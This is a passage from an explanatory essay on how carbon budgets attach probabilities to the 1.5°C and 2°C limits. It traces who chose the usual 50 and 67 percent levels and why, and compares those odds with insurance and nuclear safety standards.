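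Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so adding an error of 0.1°C raises the total uncertainty from 0.054°C to 0.114°C. The margin is then 0.22 times the uncertainty, and the chance of staying below 1.5°C falls to 59 percent. The table repeats the calculation for the other budgets and for an added error of 0.19°C, the figure Lamboll and colleagues use for the zero emissions commitment.

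| 1.5°C budget from 2026 (GtCO2) | Published probability | With an added error of 0.1°C | With an added error of 0.19°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 | 17% | 26% | 33% |
| 210 | 33% | 40% | 44% |
| 130 | 50% | 51% | 50% |
| 80 | 67% | 59% | 55% |
| 30 | 83% | 67% | 60% |
| 10 | 90% | 70% | 61% |

The added error pulls every probability towards 50 percent. It slightly raises the probabilities for the large budgets on the upper rows, because the climate might leave more room for emissions than expected. The high probabilities fall the most. The budget labelled 90 percent gives about a 70 percent chance, and the one labelled 83 percent gives the chance stated for the 80 GtCO2 budget.

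The omitted errors matter most for small budgets. The published percentage includes only the error in the TCRE, which is multiplied by future emissions. As the budget falls, that error has less effect on warming, so the stated probability rises quickly. An error in past warming or in the zero emissions commitment does not shrink in this way. For the 10 GtCO2 budget, the TCRE contributes an uncertainty of 0.04°C, less than half of the added 0.1°C.

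This also limits how much confidence emissions cuts can provide. Even if net CO2 emissions had fallen to zero at the start of 2026, the added 0.1°C would have lowered the chance of staying below 1.5°C from about 94 percent to about 71 percent. To have a 90 percent chance, people would then have to remove roughly 150 GtCO2 more than they emit.

The same added error of 0.1°C matters much less for the 2°C limit, because that limit leaves room for nearly 0.6°C of further warming from CO2. With the error included, the budget labelled 67 percent still gives about a 65 percent chance of staying within the limit, and the one labelled 90 percent gives about 87 percent.

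### The case for a narrow percentage

When the percentage covers only the TCRE, anyone with the published TCRE range and a few other inputs can rebuild the budget columns on a spreadsheet. Successive reports are also easier to compare if the percentage means the same thing each time, because a reader who sees the budget change can look for the input that changed. If the percentage combined several uncertainties, scientists could alter the budgets just by revising the width of one distribution or the assumed link between two others.

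Some of those distributions and links would have little evidence behind them. Lamboll and colleagues write that the uncertain inputs are probably related but that these relationships are "under-researched", and their main calculation treats the inputs as independent. One such judgement can change the result substantially. In their test of the zero emissions commitment, ignoring possible cooling removes 39 percent of the 1.5°C budget. A broader percentage could look more complete but depend more on such assumptions.

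But leaving an uncertainty out of the percentage has the same effect as assuming it is zero, and no scientist assumes that for the zero emissions commitment. The argument against invented distributions is strong for future methane policy but much weaker for physical quantities whose ranges the IPCC has already assessed. Forster and colleagues keep the narrow percentages in their main table and publish in their supplement a version that includes the zero emissions commitment. They also warn that budgets for low temperature limits at high probabilities become negative once the calculation includes this and the other omitted uncertainties. A reader who overlooks the words "TCRE uncertainty only" could not tell this from the main table, where every budget is positive.

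## Who chose 50 and 67 percent, and on what grounds?

No climate treaty sets a required probability. Scientists, government advisers and diplomats made the 50 and 67 percent budgets the usual ones through separate choices between 2008 and 2022. Many of them explained their reasons at the time, but few of those reasons concern how much risk of dangerous warming people should accept.

### The UK's rule for 2°C and 4°C

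The UK's Committee on Climate Change, an independent body that advises the government on emissions targets, published its first report, *Building a low-carbon economy*, in December 2008. It recommended that global greenhouse gas emissions fall to between 20 and 24 billion tonnes a year by 2050, about 50 to 60 percent below the level at the time. Cuts on that scale would meet two conditions: the committee's central expectation of warming by 2100 would be as close to 2°C as possible, and the risk of "extremely dangerous climate change" would be very low (for example, less than a 1 percent chance of 4°C).

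Warming is about as likely to end up above a central estimate as below it, so the committee was aiming for roughly an even chance of staying within 2°C, or slightly worse odds if "as close as possible" meant a little above. It also wanted a more than 99 percent chance of staying below 4°C. Setting both limits restricts how bad a failure can be as well as how often failure happens. A target that required only an even chance of staying within 2°C would allow warming of either 2.1°C or 4°C in the other half of cases.

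The committee kept the rule in later work. Its call for evidence for the *Review of the Fourth Carbon Budget* described the same objective but replaced the 1 percent figure with "a very low chance" of exceeding 4°C. The London School of Economics' *Climate Change Act briefing note* (2014) was less exact. It gave the goal as limiting warming to "no more than 2°C by 2100" with a low probability of 4°C, which omits that the UK target accepted about a one-in-two chance of exceeding 2°C.

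A year after the committee's report, Bowen and Ranger (2009), two researchers at the same university, defended an even chance of staying within 2°C as the best available. In *Mitigating climate change through reductions in greenhouse gas emissions*, they called it a "reasonable chance". They started from a range of long-term greenhouse gas concentrations that the Stern Review, a 2006 study of the economics of climate change, had proposed. After comparing the risks of inaction with the costs of cutting emissions, they concluded that the world should aim for the bottom of the range, 450 parts per million of CO2 or its equivalent in other gases. That concentration gave an even chance of staying within 2°C and a chance of much less than 5 percent of exceeding 4°C.

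Bowen and Ranger doubted that anyone could ensure better than even odds of staying below 2°C. The concentration of greenhouse gases had already reached about 435 parts per million, so there would be some chance of exceeding 2°C even if all emissions stopped immediately. They also judged that cutting yearly emissions much below 40 billion tonnes by 2020, close to the 1990 level, would be politically unfeasible and probably too expensive. They chose 50 percent partly by weighing harm against cost and partly by estimating what governments could still do.

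### A 25 percent risk, chosen for illustration

The studies that brought carbon budgets with probabilities to wide attention appeared in *Nature* in April 2009. In *Greenhouse-gas emission targets for limiting global warming to 2 °C* (2009), Meinshausen, Meinshausen and colleagues ran nearly 1,000 emissions pathways through a simple climate model, each with 600 sets of values for the model's uncertain settings, chosen to match past observations. They estimated the probability of exceeding 2°C as the share of runs in which warming passed that limit during this century.

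The table gives their results for CO2 emitted from 2000 to 2049. The budgets allow for other gases and aerosols.

| Budget for 2000–2049 (GtCO2) | Chance of exceeding 2°C | Range across published estimates of climate sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 886 | 20% | 8–37% |
| 1,000 | 25% | 10–42% |
| 1,158 | 33% | 16–51% |
| 1,437 | 50% | 29–70% |

Climate sensitivity is the warming that eventually follows from a doubling of CO2 in the air. Meinshausen and colleagues based the middle column on one illustrative estimate of it, which they chose because it closely resembled the IPCC's. The last column shows that with other published estimates, the chance that 1,000 GtCO2 would lead to more than 2°C ranges from 10 to 42 percent. The difference between a 25 and a 33 percent risk, which later mattered a good deal to policy advisers, is small compared with that range.

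The paper's abstract gives two of these budgets, 1,000 GtCO2 for a 25 percent risk and 1,440 for a 50 percent risk. Malte Meinshausen and his co-author Bill Hare explained the choice of 25 percent in a document for journalists, the Potsdam Institute's *Informal Background Q&A on Meinshausen et al. "GHG targets & 2°C"* (2009). Their answer to Question 24, about what is special about 25 percent, begins, "Frankly, not much". They add that at this level, staying within 2°C "can then at least be termed 'likely'" in the IPCC's usage. They endorse no level, because whether a risk of 1, 25 or 50 percent is too high is a value judgement for policymakers to make.

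Meinshausen and Hare did not think 25 percent was a small risk. They pointed out that in nuclear safety, aviation and food safety, people prefer risks well below one in a thousand, and that nobody would get into a car with a one-in-four chance of not arriving. They were surprised that climate policy debates sometimes treated even a 50 percent risk as acceptable.

The choice of probability could change the headline. Meinshausen and colleagues estimated that burning all the fossil fuel reserves that companies could profitably extract would release about 2,800 GtCO2. They wrote in their abstract that less than half of these reserves can still be burned by 2050, but in their press release they wrote less than a quarter. The Potsdam Institute's document explains that the two statements use different start dates and different probabilities. Most of the gap comes from the probability. About 300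 GtCO2 had already been emitted since 2000, so counting from 2009, a 50 percent risk left roughly 1,140 GtCO2, or 41 percent of reserves, while a 25 percent risk left less than 700, or under 25 percent. At the 2006 emissions rate, the budget would run out in 2027 for a 25 percent risk and in 2039 for a 50 percent risk.

The same issue of *Nature* carried a study by a team led by Myles Allen at the University of Oxford, which gave a budget of one trillion tonnes of carbon, or about 3,670 GtCO2, counted from 1750. The team found that this total would most likely cause 2°C of warming from CO2 alone. According to the Potsdam Institute, other human influences would add 10 to 40 percent, for a peak of 2.2°C to 2.8°C. Anyone who remembered a trillion tonnes as "the budget for 2°C" would therefore have accepted, without choosing to, a less than even chance of staying below 2°C.

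### Germany's advisers settle on two-thirds

In the summer of 2009, the German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU) published *Solving the climate dilemma*, a policy proposal based on Meinshausen and colleagues' results. The council proposed a worldwide limit on CO2 from fossil fuels until 2050, which governments would divide among countries by population. It listed the probability of staying within 2°C as one of four "political, i.e. negotiable" parameters, along with the start year, the end year and the year in which to count each country's population.

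The council worked out budgets for two probabilities, both from rows of the table above:

- For a 75 percent chance, it took 1,000 GtCO2, subtracted 350 for emissions from 2000 to 2009 and another 50 for future deforestation and other land use, and arrived at 600 GtCO2 for 2010–2050.
- For a 67 percent chance, it took 1,160 GtCO2, subtracted 350 and 60, and arrived at 750 GtCO2.

The council recommended the larger budget. "In order to create more political leeway", it wrote, "a greater climate risk is consciously accepted". It described both probabilities as a compromise between what was scientifically necessary and what was politically and economically feasible. It added that people would find a 50 to 90 percent chance of averting damage completely unacceptable in everyday matters such as traffic safety, but that the climate had already changed too much for a properly precautionary policy.

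The extra 150 GtCO2 noticeably increased individual countries' shares. Germany's share of 750 GtCO2 was 9.0 GtCO2, about ten years of its emissions at the 2008 rate. Its share of 600 GtCO2 would have been 7.2 GtCO2, or about eight years. The council did not present this comparison because its 75 percent option also counted each country's emissions since 1990. On that basis, Germany, Russia and the United States had already used more than their shares. The recommended option therefore both required a lower probability and stopped counting past emissions, and the second change mattered far more to rich countries.

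In a 2012 *Rolling Stone* essay that helped popularize the carbon budget, the American climate activist Bill McKibben used stricter odds, an 80 percent chance of staying below 2°C. This matches the strictest row of Meinshausen and colleagues' table, which gives 886 GtCO2 for a 20 percent risk of exceeding 2°C. Within four years, campaigners and official advisers had used odds matching every row of the table, from McKibben's 20 percent risk to the UK committee's risk of about 50 percent.

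### How the IPCC came to list several levels

The IPCC's 2007 assessment contained no carbon budget of this kind. *Changing climate change* (Lahn, 2020) uses interviews and IPCC documents to trace how the idea entered the next one. Governments had asked for information about specific temperature limits, but nobody had asked for a budget. The scientists writing the chapter on long-term climate change wanted something new to report, and several of them had worked on the 2009 studies. Allen and Meinshausen both contributed to the chapter. The scientists also had a practical reason to involve the IPCC. When they presented their *Nature* papers to climate negotiators in 2009, they heard that the findings would have to "go through the IPCC process" before policymakers could really consider them.

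As part of that process, government delegates meet to approve a report's summary line by line. Delegates from 116 governments met in Stockholm in September 2013. The draft summary gave a carbon budget for only one probability. Under that budget, total emissions would have to stay below 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon for warming from CO2 alone since 1861–1880 to be "likely" less than 2°C.

According to the *Earth Negotiations Bulletin* (2013), which reports on international environmental meetings, Japan then questioned the word "likely", and the authors offered to explain it as a probability of 66 percent or more. The United States warned against language that readers could interpret as prescribing policy. An informal group took up the question, and the delegates then agreed on a text with three probabilities. The table adds the equivalent in GtCO2.

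| Chance that CO2-caused warming stays below 2°C | Total emissions since 1861–1880 (billion tonnes of carbon) | Equivalent (GtCO2) |
|---|---|---|
| More than 33% | 1,560 | 5,720 |
| More than 50% | 1,210 | 4,440 |
| More than 66% | 1,000 | 3,670 |

A number of delegates agreed that this text was "more policy-neutral". A single level could look like the IPCC's recommendation on how much risk to accept, so the summary also included the 33 and 50 percent budgets and left the choice to the reader. The *Bulletin* mentions no delegate who argued that a given chance of failure was tolerable or intolerable, but it does not report the informal group's discussion.

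A list of options is not completely neutral either. The strictest budget on this one had up to a one-in-three chance of failure, and the list did not offer governments the odds in McKibben's essay. The two outer values are also the boundaries of "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's likelihood scale, so the delegates had replaced one word from that scale with numbers from the same scale.

In Stockholm, according to Lahn, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the reference to cumulative emissions, and critics complained that a chart of warming against total CO2 ignored other greenhouse gases. These were the fiercest objections, and they had little to do with probability. The budget was among the last parts of the summary to be approved. Throughout the meeting, the authors stayed in touch with colleagues elsewhere who could compile new figures when delegates asked.

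Governments changed the numbers again in 2014, when the IPCC prepared a table of budgets for its Synthesis Report. Some developing countries wanted a limit stricter than 2°C and asked for budgets for 1.5°C. Small island states and the least developed countries had proposed that limit only in December 2008, too late for Meinshausen and colleagues, who had designed their study more than two years earlier. Most later research had also concentrated on 2°C, so the IPCC's authors had to construct the 1.5°C figures from model runs designed for higher temperatures. Scientists told Lahn that the figures had a weak basis in the literature, and that the authors included them because they feared some countries would otherwise oppose the whole table.

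Here, governments whose people had a great deal to lose bargained over how much warming to consider. Lahn describes no similar bargaining over the probabilities. The countries that asked for a stricter temperature limit received budgets at the same probability levels as everyone else, with no column added for a higher one.

In 2021 the IPCC's summary table added 17 and 83 percent to the existing levels of 33, 50 and 67. The five levels are evenly spaced from one-sixth to five-sixths, rounded to whole percentages, and the outer two mark the ends of the IPCC's usual "likely" range. Even spacing is convenient for showing how widely an estimate is spread, but it would be an odd way to list acceptable risks. Hardly anyone would adopt a plan to get a 17 percent chance of success, and a list meant for that purpose would probably include 95 or 99 percent.

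### Reading probabilities into the Paris Agreement

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments agreed to hold warming "well below 2°C" and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C, but they gave no probability for either limit. Lamboll and colleagues report that people generally take the agreement to mean a 50 percent chance of staying below 1.5°C and anywhere from a 66 to a 90 percent chance of staying below 2°C.

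The wording partly supports this reading. "Hold" is a firmer commitment than "pursue efforts", so it makes sense to demand better odds for 2°C than for 1.5°C. "Well below" also suggests a margin of safety. By 2015, advisers and scientists working on 2°C had used "likely" as a standard for several years, and 66 percent was the obvious lower end of the range.

But a lower temperature limit could also provide the margin below 2°C. In Forster and colleagues' 2026 figures, an 83 percent chance of staying within 2°C allows almost the same budget as a 50 percent chance of staying within 1.8°C. The choice of probability matters more, because the 67 percent budget for 2°C is 260 GtCO2 larger than the 90 percent budget. The usual reading of "well below 2°C" therefore doesn't settle whether the budget includes about six years of emissions at the present rate.

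Feasibility probably explains the 50 percent for 1.5°C better than the wording does. In 2009, the lowest-emission pathways that Meinshausen and colleagues examined offered at best a 50 percent chance of staying below 1.5°C, with about 750 GtCO2 emitted between 2000 and 2050. Emissions then continued to rise, which made better odds even harder to achieve. Bowen and Ranger had accepted an even chance of staying below 2°C because they doubted that governments could do better. When attention moved to 1.5°C, people accepted an even chance for that limit and came to expect better odds for 2°C.

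The IPCC built both probabilities into its 2022 report on cutting emissions, which sorts scenarios into classes. The strictest class contains scenarios that "limit warming to 1.5°C (>50%) with no or limited overshoot". To qualify, a scenario must meet two tests:

- It must have a greater than 50 percent chance that warming is below 1.5°C in 2100.
- Its chance of reaching or exceeding 1.5°C at some point during the century must be no more than 67 percent.

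Limited overshoot means exceeding 1.5°C by up to about 0.1°C for up to several decades. A scenario with only a one-in-three chance of staying below 1.5°C throughout the century can therefore belong to the class. The 50 percent in the name refers to the temperature in 2100, by which time warming may have peaked and declined. The 50 percent carbon budget is stricter because it is meant to give an even chance that warming never passes 1.5°C.

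The IPCC's main class for 2°C requires a greater than 67 percent chance of staying below the limit for the whole century. In the same set of definitions, 67 percent is also the highest acceptable chance of temporarily exceeding 1.5°C.

### How much of this was a judgement about risk?

The two-thirds level comes mainly from the IPCC's vocabulary, in which "likely" means at least a two-in-three chance. Scientists use the word for findings of every kind. The summary that delegates approved in Stockholm also calls 1983–2012 "likely" the warmest 30-year period of the last 1,400 years in the Northern Hemisphere. If that is wrong, climate historians will correct it and nobody will be harmed. A two-in-three chance may be enough to make such a finding worth reporting, but that doesn't justify accepting a one-in-three chance of dangerous warming. The best reason Meinshausen and Hare gave for their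 own level was that it allowed them to use the word "likely".

The 50 percent level, by contrast, comes from the central estimate, which scientists report whether or not anyone has thought about risk. Allen's trillion tonnes and the UK committee's "central expectation" both started from central estimates. The argument that better odds were not achievable was an additional justification.

That argument is serious, and any sensible decision about risk considers the cost of reducing it. But a 50 percent risk could be the lowest that governments can manage and still be intolerable. If governments accept a risk only because it is the lowest achievable, they should reduce it as soon as they find a way to. The same reasoning will also justify a higher risk if 50 percent becomes unachievable. A judgement about what is tolerable would have to start with the harm, and it would not change simply because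 governments had delayed.

The UK rule came closest to being based on the harm, since the committee tolerated a much smaller chance of 4°C than of 2°C. But the committee offered 1 percent only as an example of a very low level. Bowen and Ranger, working on the same problem a year later, wrote "much less than 5 percent" for the same outcome. Both figures reflect the view that 4°C would be far worse than 2°C, but neither document shows a calculation that favors one number over the other.

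WBGU's choice of 67 percent was the most deliberate. The council considered a safer level, 75 percent, but rejected it and said it hoped the lower figure would improve the chance of agreement at the Copenhagen climate conference in December 2009. Governments left Copenhagen without the binding global budget that the council had proposed, so within months its reason for accepting the extra risk no longer applied. Two-thirds remained in use because it was also the threshold for "likely" and because the IPCC kept publishing carbon budgets for it.

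## Is an even or two-in-three chance good enough?

Governments rarely mention odds when they talk about temperature limits. In July 2009 the UK government wrote that global temperatures "must rise no more than 2°C", and Ed Miliband, the minister responsible for climate policy, spoke of "a maximum of two degrees". The European Union used similar language. Anderson and Bows (2011), in *Beyond 'dangerous' climate change*, compared these statements with the risk that British policy accepted.

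Neither government had said what chance of exceeding 2°C it would tolerate, so the two researchers, both at the University of Manchester, used the IPCC's likelihood scale to infer one from the official language. They concluded that the language implied a maximum chance of 5 to 33 percent. The carbon budgets in UK law were based on an analysis that gave a 63 percent chance of exceeding 2°C, and even that figure assumed other countries would keep to their shares of the global total.

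Their inference is open to question, because the IPCC's scale grades scientific findings, while "must" expresses a duty. But whatever exact probability "must" implies, no ordinary reading of "must rise no more than 2°C" allows a 63 percent chance of exceeding that limit. The Committee on Climate Change had warned, in a passage Anderson and Bows quote, that "it is not now possible to ensure with high likelihood" that warming stays below 2°C. The ministers' statements left out this qualification.

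Leaving out the odds can also mislead people who have to prepare for climate change. Anderson and Bows point out that most detailed work on adaptation, where it used numbers, assumed 2°C of warming. If the chance of exceeding 2°C is 63 percent, a city that sized its drains and flood defences for 2°C would probably find them too small. Anderson and Bows add that newer research had found worse damage at 2°C than scientists expected when governments adopted the limit, which strengthened the case for keeping the chance of exceeding it low.

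### Insurers and nuclear plants

British actuaries, who assess financial risk for insurers and pension funds, have compared carbon budgets with the standards of their own profession. Their professional body, the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, publishes reports on climate risk with the University of Exeter. Its report *Climate Scorpion* (2024) introduced "planetary solvency", which treats the natural systems that people depend on somewhat like an insurance company's capital. Trust, Saye and colleagues (2025) developed this idea in *Planetary Solvency* and used it to criticise the odds in carbon budgets.

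European insurers must hold enough capital to survive a one-in-200-year loss, which leaves a 0.5 percent chance that an insurer fails in any one year. Nuclear facilities have to withstand hazards "on a 1 in 10,000 basis". Trust and colleagues compare these figures with carbon budgets that offer a 50 percent chance of success, or 66 percent at best. Meinshausen and Hare made a similar comparison with aviation in 2009. Sandy Trust, the lead author of the actuaries' reports, has described the chance of failure accepted for carbon budgets as a "hundred times greater" than the one for insurers, according to Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication.

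The factor of a hundred comes from dividing 50 percent by 0.5 percent, but the 50 percent is a chance of failure over decades and the 0.5 percent is a chance per year. An insurer that ran the full permitted risk every year would have a 12 percent chance of failing within 25 years and a 33 percent chance within 80 years (1 − 0.995⁸⁰ = 0.33). The 80-year chance is the same as the chance of failure under a 67 percent carbon budget. Over 25 years, a 50 percent chance of failure is about four times what an insurer is allowed. The shorter period is the fairer comparison for 1.5°C, since Forster and colleagues expect human-caused warming to reach that level around 2030 if emissions continue at their current rate.

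The conversion weakens the nuclear comparison much less. If 1 in 10,000 is a yearly figure, as is usual for such hazards, it amounts to 0.8 percent over 80 years, and a plant that meets the standard should withstand the hazard if it occurs.

Insurance may also be too lenient a comparison. Other insurers can take over a failed insurer's policies, but a stable climate has no substitute, so people might reasonably want better odds for it than for a company. The actuaries' ratio is far too high, but an even chance still does not look safe after the ratio is corrected.

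The actuaries also think the real odds are worse than the published ones. In *Parasol Lost*, Trust, Bettis and colleagues (2026) review research on climate sensitivity, which the IPCC puts at about 3°C, with a 90 percent probability that it lies between 2°C and 5°C. They argue that the true value could be near the top of that range, citing satellite measurements of the heat Earth is gaining, evidence from ancient climates and the recent acceleration of warming. They conclude that current budgets will not come close to holding warming to 1.5°C.

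That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. Climate sensitivity describes warming that takes centuries to develop fully, whereas the budgets depend on the TCRE, and a high climate sensitivity does not necessarily mean a high TCRE. Trust and colleagues also write that gases already in the air would cause further warming even if emissions stopped today. That would be true if concentrations stayed constant, but the oceans and land would keep absorbing CO2, which is partly why the IPCC's best estimate of the zero emissions commitment is zero. If the actuaries are right about sensitivity, though, a budget labelled 50 percent probably gives less than an even chance. Correcting that label would still leave open what chance people should accept.

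### A miss is not a plane crash

Warming of 1.52°C does only a little more damage than warming of 1.48°C. An even chance of exceeding 1.5°C is therefore much less serious than an even chance of a plane crash, provided that any excess is likely to be small.

On the published figures, the 2026 budget of 130 GtCO2 gives a 50 percent chance of exceeding 1.5°C but only a 10 percent chance of exceeding 1.6°C, so four out of five misses of the 1.5°C limit would be by less than a tenth of a degree. However, these percentages account only for uncertainty in the TCRE. Adding an error of 0.19°C, the figure Lamboll and colleagues use for the zero emissions commitment, raises the chance of exceeding 1.6°C to about a third, and only about one miss in three would then be by less than a tenth of a degree.

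Tipping points weaken this defence in a different way. Beyond these thresholds, changes in the climate system such as the collapse of the Greenland ice sheet or the dieback of the Amazon rainforest drive themselves forward and may be irreversible. *Parasol Lost*, by Trust and colleagues, cites research that identified 16 parts of the climate system with such thresholds. Crossing one could make others easier to cross. According to the paper, if the Atlantic circulation collapsed and the world warmed by 2.5°C, more than half the land suitable for growing wheat and maize could be lost. The paper also warns of a point of no return, after which people might be unable to stabilise the climate near conditions they could adapt to.

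Scientists don't know exactly where these thresholds are, and there is no reason to expect one right at 1.5°C. Each extra tenth of a degree adds some chance of crossing one, so expected harm rises gradually even though actual harm may jump. Missing the limit slightly would usually do only a little more harm than meeting it, but in a few cases it could do vastly more, permanently. The gradual rise in expected harm is therefore a good reason to reject the idea that disaster begins at 1.5°C, but it doesn't show how likely the worst outcomes are.

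### One budget with several descriptions

If harm grows gradually with warming, the choice of temperature limit is partly a matter of convention, and the probability attached to a carbon budget depends on that choice. The budgets published by Forster and colleagues show how much the probability changes with the limit. Each row of the table below groups limits and probabilities that allow nearly the same emissions from the start of 2026.

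| Budget (GtCO2) | Equivalent descriptions |
|---|---|
| 130 | 50% chance of staying below 1.5°C; 90% chance of staying below 1.6°C |
| 480–500 | 10% for 1.5°C; 50% for 1.7°C; 90% for 1.9°C |
| 680–700 | 50% for 1.8°C; 67% for 1.9°C; 83% for 2.0°C |

A government could describe a plan for 130 GtCO2 either way, and the emissions, the expected damage and the costs would be the same.

The calculation shows why loosening the limit by 0.1°C raises the chance of meeting it by 40 percentage points. Adding back the 220 GtCO2 for recent emissions and feedbacks gives 350 GtCO2, which causes 0.16°C of warming at the central TCRE of 0.45°C per 1,000 GtCO2 and 0.24°C at the 90th percentile of 0.68°C. The extra confidence therefore requires 0.08°C more room for warming. Most of the remaining 0.02°C is taken up by the formula's slightly larger allowance for non-CO2 warming at the looser limit.

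For larger budgets, the temperature limit must be raised further to gain the same confidence of staying below it, because the uncertainty in the TCRE applies to more CO2. At around 690 GtCO2, raising the limit by a tenth of a degree only increases the probability from 50 to 67 percent, and a second tenth increases it to 83 percent.

Whether 50 percent is too low therefore depends on which limit it applies to and what happens beyond that limit. A 50 percent chance of staying below 1.5°C is reckless if severe damage begins just above 1.5°C, but if the damage begins at 1.6°C, the same budget gives a 90 percent chance of avoiding it. A critic who wanted 90 percent could get it by raising the limit by a tenth of a degree, without any reduction in emissions.

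The two descriptions are less interchangeable than the table suggests, though. With the added error of 0.19°C, 130 GtCO2 still gives about an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, but its chance of staying below 1.6°C drops from 90 to about 67 percent. A 90 percent chance with the same budget would require a limit of nearly 1.8°C. The more modest-sounding description, an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, is more reliable because the omitted uncertainties barely affect it.

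They also serve different purposes. An engineer designing a sea wall needs to know how much warming to prepare for, and "very likely below 1.6°C" is more useful for that than "an even chance of 1.5°C", if the percentage can be trusted. Anderson and Bows's complaint about adaptation was essentially that planners were treating a central aim as an upper bound.

### When high confidence leaves no budget

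Defenders of the usual odds can reply that better odds are no longer available, which is nearly true at 1.5°C. The 90 percent budget is only 10 GtCO2, and applying the insurers' 99.5 percent to the decades ahead would give about −45 GtCO2, even when the percentages account only for uncertainty in the TCRE. Trust and colleagues concede that budgets with a higher probability turn negative. They recommend cutting emissions to zero as fast as possible and removing greenhouse gases from the air.

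But high confidence is impossible only for strict limits. The budget for a 90 percent chance of staying below 2°C is 600 GtCO2, or about 14 years of current emissions. When a limit and a confidence level together allow no further emissions, governments can lower the confidence level or raise the limit. They have generally kept the limit and accepted a lower chance of meeting it.

There are good reasons to keep the 1.5°C limit. The countries most exposed to climate damage fought for it, and a target can still push emissions down even if the world will probably miss it. Raising the official limit to 1.6°C or 1.7°C could also lead governments to raise it again whenever they fall behind. But keeping the limit while the odds worsen hides how much the goal has weakened, because the public remembers the temperature and seldom hears the probability. In 2009, Bowen and Ranger were more candid than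 most in saying that they were settling for even odds.

### Can governments tighten policy later?

On the second of Rogelj's two readings, a 50 percent budget means an even chance of having to tighten policy later, which is much easier to accept than an even chance of failure. Insurers who work to the 0.5 percent figure also make corrections as they go. Trust and colleagues describe a cycle in which companies regularly reassess their risks and act when one approaches an agreed limit.

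There is hardly any time left to learn more about the TCRE before the 1.5°C budgets are used up. Suppose the TCRE is really 0.63 instead of 0.45. Emitting the entire 130 GtCO2 would then cause only 0.02°C more warming than expected, which scientists could not detect in the temperature record because the likely range for human-caused warming to date is half a degree wide. They may learn about the TCRE in other ways, but they would have to do so quickly. If emissions fell in a straight line to meet the 50 percent budget, the cumulative total would pass the 83 percent budget of 30 GtCO2 after about nine months and the 67 percent budget of 80 GtCO2 in a little over two years.

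Correction is more plausible for 2°C. The table shows what would happen if governments followed the 50-year straight-line decline that the 50 percent budget allows and then learned that the TCRE was higher than the central estimate. The last two columns give the years left to reach zero.

| What governments learn | Budget they should have followed (GtCO2) | If they learn it in 2036 | If they learn it in 2046 |
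|---|---|---|---|
| TCRE is as expected | 1,050 | 40 years | 30 years |
| TCRE is at its 67th percentile | 860 | 29 years | 15 years |
| TCRE is at its 83rd percentile | 690 | 19 years | 1 year |

A moderate surprise in 2036 would require governments to cut emissions about 40 percent faster than planned, which is difficult but conceivable. If the same news came ten years later, they would have to cut twice as fast. A larger surprise in 2046 would leave less than one year's emissions in the budget, and no policy could cut emissions fast enough to stay within it.

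Energy systems change slowly because power stations, steelworks and heating systems last for decades and are usually cheapest to replace when they wear out. Anything built in the first ten years of a relaxed plan will probably still be running when the bad news arrives, and faster cuts would mean closing it early. Anderson and Bows criticised the common view that larger cuts later can make up for missed cuts now. They noted that its supporters often counted on technologies such as carbon capture, which could not deliver cuts as fast as the official statements on 2°C required.

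Governments could also let warming pass the limit and then bring it back down by removing CO2 from the air. Forster and colleagues write that when the excess is small, removing a tonne of CO2 probably undoes the warming from emitting one, but that this is less true when the excess is larger. Cooling the planet would not necessarily restore an ice sheet that had started to collapse.

Someone also has to be responsible for making the correction. Bowen and Ranger, who accepted an even chance, wanted any climate agreement to include from the start ways to update the long-term goal, as well as ways to hold policymakers to account. Without a review date and an obligation to act on the review, governments could still do what Rogelj's second reading describes, but they will probably end up with the first.

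### The tail and the two-part rule

A single percentage marks one point on a range of outcomes and doesn't show how bad the failures could be. As an example, the table gives the chances for the 67 percent budget for 2°C, 860 GtCO2, under three assumptions: the IPCC's bell curve for the TCRE, the lognormal curve with the same likely range, and the bell curve with an added error of 0.19°C.

| Assumption | Chance of staying below 2°C | Chance of exceeding 2.5°C |
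|---|---|---|
| Bell curve for the TCRE | 67% | 0.15% |
| Lognormal curve for the TCRE | 72% | 2.0% |
| Bell curve plus an error of 0.19°C | 62% | 1.6% |

The chance of staying below 2°C differs by ten percentage points across the rows, but the chance of exceeding 2.5°C varies by a factor of about 13. The lognormal curve gives the highest chance of staying below 2°C and also the highest chance of exceeding 2.5°C, because more of its probability lies at low values of the TCRE and its upper tail is longer. Someone who compared the three cases only by the chance of staying below 2°C, the percentage usually given, would choose the one most likely to exceed 2.5°C.

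A two-part rule also limits the chance of that outcome, as the UK committee and Bowen and Ranger did with 4°C. If a rule required at least a 60 percent chance of staying below 2°C and at most a 1 percent chance of exceeding 2.5°C, a budget of 860 GtCO2 would meet it under the first assumption but not under the other two.

This also resolves much of the dispute over insurers' standards. A standard that requires the chance of failure to be below 1 percent cannot be met for 1.5°C, and may be unreasonable if exceeding that limit slightly does little extra harm. The standard makes more sense for an outcome as serious as insolvency, and may be achievable for such an outcome. With the added error of 0.19°C, a budget of 130 GtCO2 gives an even chance of staying below 1.5°C and about a 0.6 percent chance of exceeding 2°C. Trust and colleagues similarly describe the purpose of risk management as keeping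 the probability of very bad outcomes acceptably small.

How much the second limit adds depends on how high it is set and what assessors include. If they calculate everything from the TCRE, a limit as high as 4°C has almost no effect, because the 50 percent budget for 2°C gives only about a 0.01 percent chance of reaching 4°C, even on the lognormal curve. The second limit matters much more if they must also consider tipping points and other processes that the usual percentage leaves out, though these are also the hardest to quantify. Bowen and Ranger acknowledged that finding emissions paths that satisfy both of their conditions "is not a problem that can be solved exactly".

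Choosing the second limit also requires some idea of how bad the outcome would be. Trust and colleagues report estimates that 3°C of warming would make the world economy 2 to 44 percent smaller in 2100. They suggest starting from the highest estimate and lowering it only if evidence shows it is too high. This is sensible for a danger that people can't undo, but someone can nearly always produce a higher estimate, so the approach would need a rule for which estimates are credible enough to count. Writing that rule would involve much the same judgement about evidence and risk as choosing the percentage.

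## How did the budgets change as the science changed?

A remaining carbon budget shrinks every year as people emit CO2, and it also changes when scientists revise the numbers behind it. Published figures mix the two effects because each new estimate starts from a later date. Between 2014 and 2021, revisions added about 300 GtCO2 to the budget for a 50% chance of staying within 1.5°C. Revisions since then have removed about 120 GtCO2.

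### The first budget for 1.5°C

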